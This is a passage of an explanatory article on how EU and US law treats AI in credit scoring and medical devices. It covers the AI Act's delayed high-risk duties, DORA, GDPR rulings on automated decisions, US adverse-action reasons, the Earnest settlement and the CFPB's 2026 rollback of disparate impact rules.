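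Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten if someone has died. Such incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. In lending, the most likely reason for a report is unlawful discrimination. But discrimination is rarely evident from one refusal, so the provider will probably have nothing to report unless someone compares how the model treats different groups. Reports of missed sepsis cases are rare for a similar reason.

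### The same duties in medical devices

Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that device law requires an outside body to assess before sale. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert would normally be high-risk. An antibiotic adviser would be too, even if it shows the basis for its recommendations and is therefore exempt from device regulation in the United States.

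Medical devices that use AI carry the same duties as credit scoring, but the evidence differs. The data must represent the patients who will be treated, and an input fault might be a faulty sensor instead of a mistyped income. Under the 2026 amendment, the body that assesses the device also checks the AI requirements in the same procedure, so the maker does not need two separate approvals. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

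Device makers complained of overlapping rules. The amendment lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already protects people at least as well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The amendment went further for machinery by moving most of the AI requirements into machinery law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices in a separate bill. Device makers already avoid duplicate incident reports, because they report injuries under device law and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

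As deployers, hospitals that use these devices will have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The FDA leaves much of this to each hospital.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for credit scoring were due to start. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

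| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the draft came out in May. More than 110 businesses in the EU had lobbied for a two-year pause.

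In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but were concerned about postponing the main protections while AI was changing so quickly. Digital rights groups opposed the delay.

The missing standards are a good reason to postpone some of the duties. A provider cannot know whether it has tested for enough kinds of attack until someone decides what is enough. But a lender does not need a European standard to keep logs, set pass marks or compare predictions with defaults, and banks already do much of this. The EU could have started with those duties.

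The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use on the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply. It is unclear when retraining on newer data would count as a significant change, so a cautious lender might leave an ageing model alone to keep the exemption, even as drift makes it less accurate. A private bank's old model has no deadline for compliance, whereas systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

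### Security rules that already apply to European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, payment firms and most other regulated financial companies, though a lender without a banking licence may fall outside it. DORA protects a bank's computer systems in general, including its scoring model.

DORA requires a bank to test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for a more demanding test, normally every three years, in which specialists simulate real attacks on live systems. At the bank in the example, they might try to alter the model's parameters or raise its 10% risk limit. DORA requires controls on employees' access as well as on outsiders', so it deals with insider tampering more directly than Article 15 does.

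A bank must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. A fuller report follows within three days of the first, and a final one within a month after that. Supervisors learn of a major attack much sooner than they would under the AI Act's 15-day rule.

DORA also covers outside suppliers. Another company's LLM that the bank uses over the internet to read payslips would normally count as a technology service under DORA. The bank remains responsible for the result and must record the contract in a register. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for ending the contract without disrupting its business.

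Such a plan is harder to carry out for an LLM than for data storage, because a replacement model may read the same payslip differently. The bank could prepare by running a second supplier's model on a sample of payslips every few months and investigating the differences. It would then know roughly how many errors a sudden switch would cause.

A bank with a good exit plan could still be in trouble if hundreds of others needed to leave the same supplier at once, so EU financial supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Banks often use language models through these companies' clouds, but oversight of a cloud may not include checking how the models on it behave.

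DORA does not set standards for the accuracy of a model's predictions. A scoring model that underestimates every borrower's risk could run for years without a reportable incident, as long as the system stays available and nobody tampers with it. The AI Act's accuracy requirements, which start in December 2027, are meant to address this problem.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits automated refusals. A company may make a purely automated decision with serious effects on someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result.

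To avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, a credit bureau could once argue that it only calculated a score, and a lender could argue that a person made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected the bureau's argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it outlined the method but kept the weights secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

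The ruling sets no exact limit on how much influence a score may have. A lender would have difficulty arguing that its staff really decide if it refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants, but would have a better case if it refuses 60% after reading each file.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

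The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, adds protection specific to loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for an explanation from a person, give their own view and request a review of the decision. The directive also bars lenders from using social network data in the assessment. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but this right will have little effect on credit before December 2027.

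### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act for lenders. The main law on refusals is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, "you failed to reach our qualifying score" does not count as a specific reason.

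A scorecard makes the duty fairly easy to meet. In this invented example, an applicant needs 200 points and gets 160.

| Factor | Maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | This applicant | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 110 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 60 | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Income compared with debts | 60 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
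| Total | 280 | 210 | 160 | 50 |

The lender would tell her that she uses too much of her existing credit and that her credit history is too short. This method compares her with applicants who just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts it and also allows a comparison with all applicants. Comparing her with the maximum for each factor would be misleading. She falls furthest short on paying on time, by 45 points, but people who got the loan fall short by about as many.

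### When factors depend on each other

In a more complex model, a factor may not be worth a fixed number of points. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 4% risk of default. Heavy use of credit alone adds one percentage point, and so does a short credit history, but the two together add ten. A low income always adds three. The woman refused at the start has all three weaknesses, so her risk is 4 + 10 + 3 = 17%. Three reasonable methods give different breakdowns of how much each factor contributed.

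| Method | Heavy credit use | Short history | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a typical applicant this one weakness | 1 point | 1 point | 3 points |
| Average the effect over every order of adding the weaknesses | 5 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Remove this one weakness from the woman's application | 9 points | 9 points | 3 points |

The first method gives income as the main reason, but with a normal income her risk would still have been 14% and the lender would still have refused her. If she had used less of her credit, her risk would have been 8% and she would have got the loan. The second method, Shapley values, is popular for explaining machine-learning models and ranks the factors correctly here. The third shows how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the EU court suggested.

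Real models can have hundreds of inputs, many of them related. If two inputs measure debt, the effect of debt may be split between them, so that neither appears among the main reasons even though debt caused the refusal. A lender can reduce this problem by grouping related inputs before ranking them. It can also test the stated reasons by changing the facts they name and running the model again. If the applicant would still be refused after a large improvement in all of those facts, the notice probably omits something important.

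A complex model does not excuse a lender from giving the specific reasons that US law requires. A lender that cannot produce accurate reasons should use a model it can explain.

### Earnest: untested models and a drop-down menu

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it uses models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presented the case as one about AI (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), but some of the alleged faults involved simple tools. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

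In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at an applicant's former college. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

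A disparate impact test compares the results with and without such a factor. Suppose a lender runs its model on 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants.

| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the college default rate | 420 | 600 | 0.70 |
| Without it | 510 | 600 | 0.85 |

Testers often look more closely when the ratio is below 0.8, a rule of thumb borrowed from employment law. The lender then has to assess how much the factor helps predict defaults. If the model predicts almost as well without the factor, the lender has little reason to keep it when it causes 90 people to be refused loans.

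The state also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. Staff had chosen the factors behind those decisions without firm procedures for checking whether those factors predicted default. The Epic Sepsis Model had a similar weakness because its training data partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A lender can avoid this problem by training its model on whether borrowers repaid.

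Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model's decisions and interest rates. Earnest had no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording the reasons. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. As with Zillow's alleged overlays, nobody could easily separate the model's errors from the staff's.

The refusal notices were sometimes inaccurate because employees had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the factors in the models, such as the college default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work one out without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

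Earnest agreed to test its models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from staff. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It has to use interpretable models and be able to check every reason on every notice. The settlement bans the college default rate and school rank as inputs. Earnest must keep records of its lending decisions for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

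Earnest already had a policy requiring a written certificate that new lending criteria complied with fair-lending rules, but its compliance officer never received one. The settlement may work better because Earnest must send the state a report on its first review and then annual reports for three more years, and the state can ask for the underlying data.

### What federal fair-lending law still requires

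Federal law gives lenders less reason to run such tests than it did in 2025. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The changes took effect on 21 July.

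Lenders still have to give specific reasons for a refusal. Intentional discrimination is also still illegal, including choosing a neutral-looking factor, such as a postcode, to exclude a protected group. Regulation B also contains a small reliability requirement. A scoring system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if the system is statistically sound and the lender revalidates it regularly. The system may not count old age against anyone. Banks also have model risk guidance, but it is not enforceable.

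Disparate impact still matters for home loans, because the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change is likely to mainly affect credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending. The CFPB notes that state laws are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Massachusetts could therefore probably bring much of the Earnest case again. The state's complaint about inaccurate refusal notices does not depend on disparate impact, and the state also alleged that using college default rates was an unfair practice under its own law.

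A ban on intentional discrimination is poorly suited to machine learning. A model can rely on a combination of shopping habits and address that predicts default partly because it tracks race, even if nobody at the lender intended or noticed this. A disparate impact test could detect the problem, but federal law no longer gives lenders a clear reason to run one for personal loans. Testing is also difficult because lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about their race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses. The EU, by contrast, requires providers to look for bias and lets them use sensitive data to do so.

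The CFPB argues from the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The bureau reads this phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. Opponents reply that Regulation B recognised disparate impact for decades and that congressional reports from the 1970s supported it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing the bureau, warns of more harmful lending algorithms. Two of its fellow plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies test for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in the result.

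Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs in that lawsuit, filed in May in Washington, did not ask the court to suspend the rule and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It expects an appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender that makes only personal loans in states without their own disparate impact rules therefore has little legal incentive to test for disparate impact while the cases continue.
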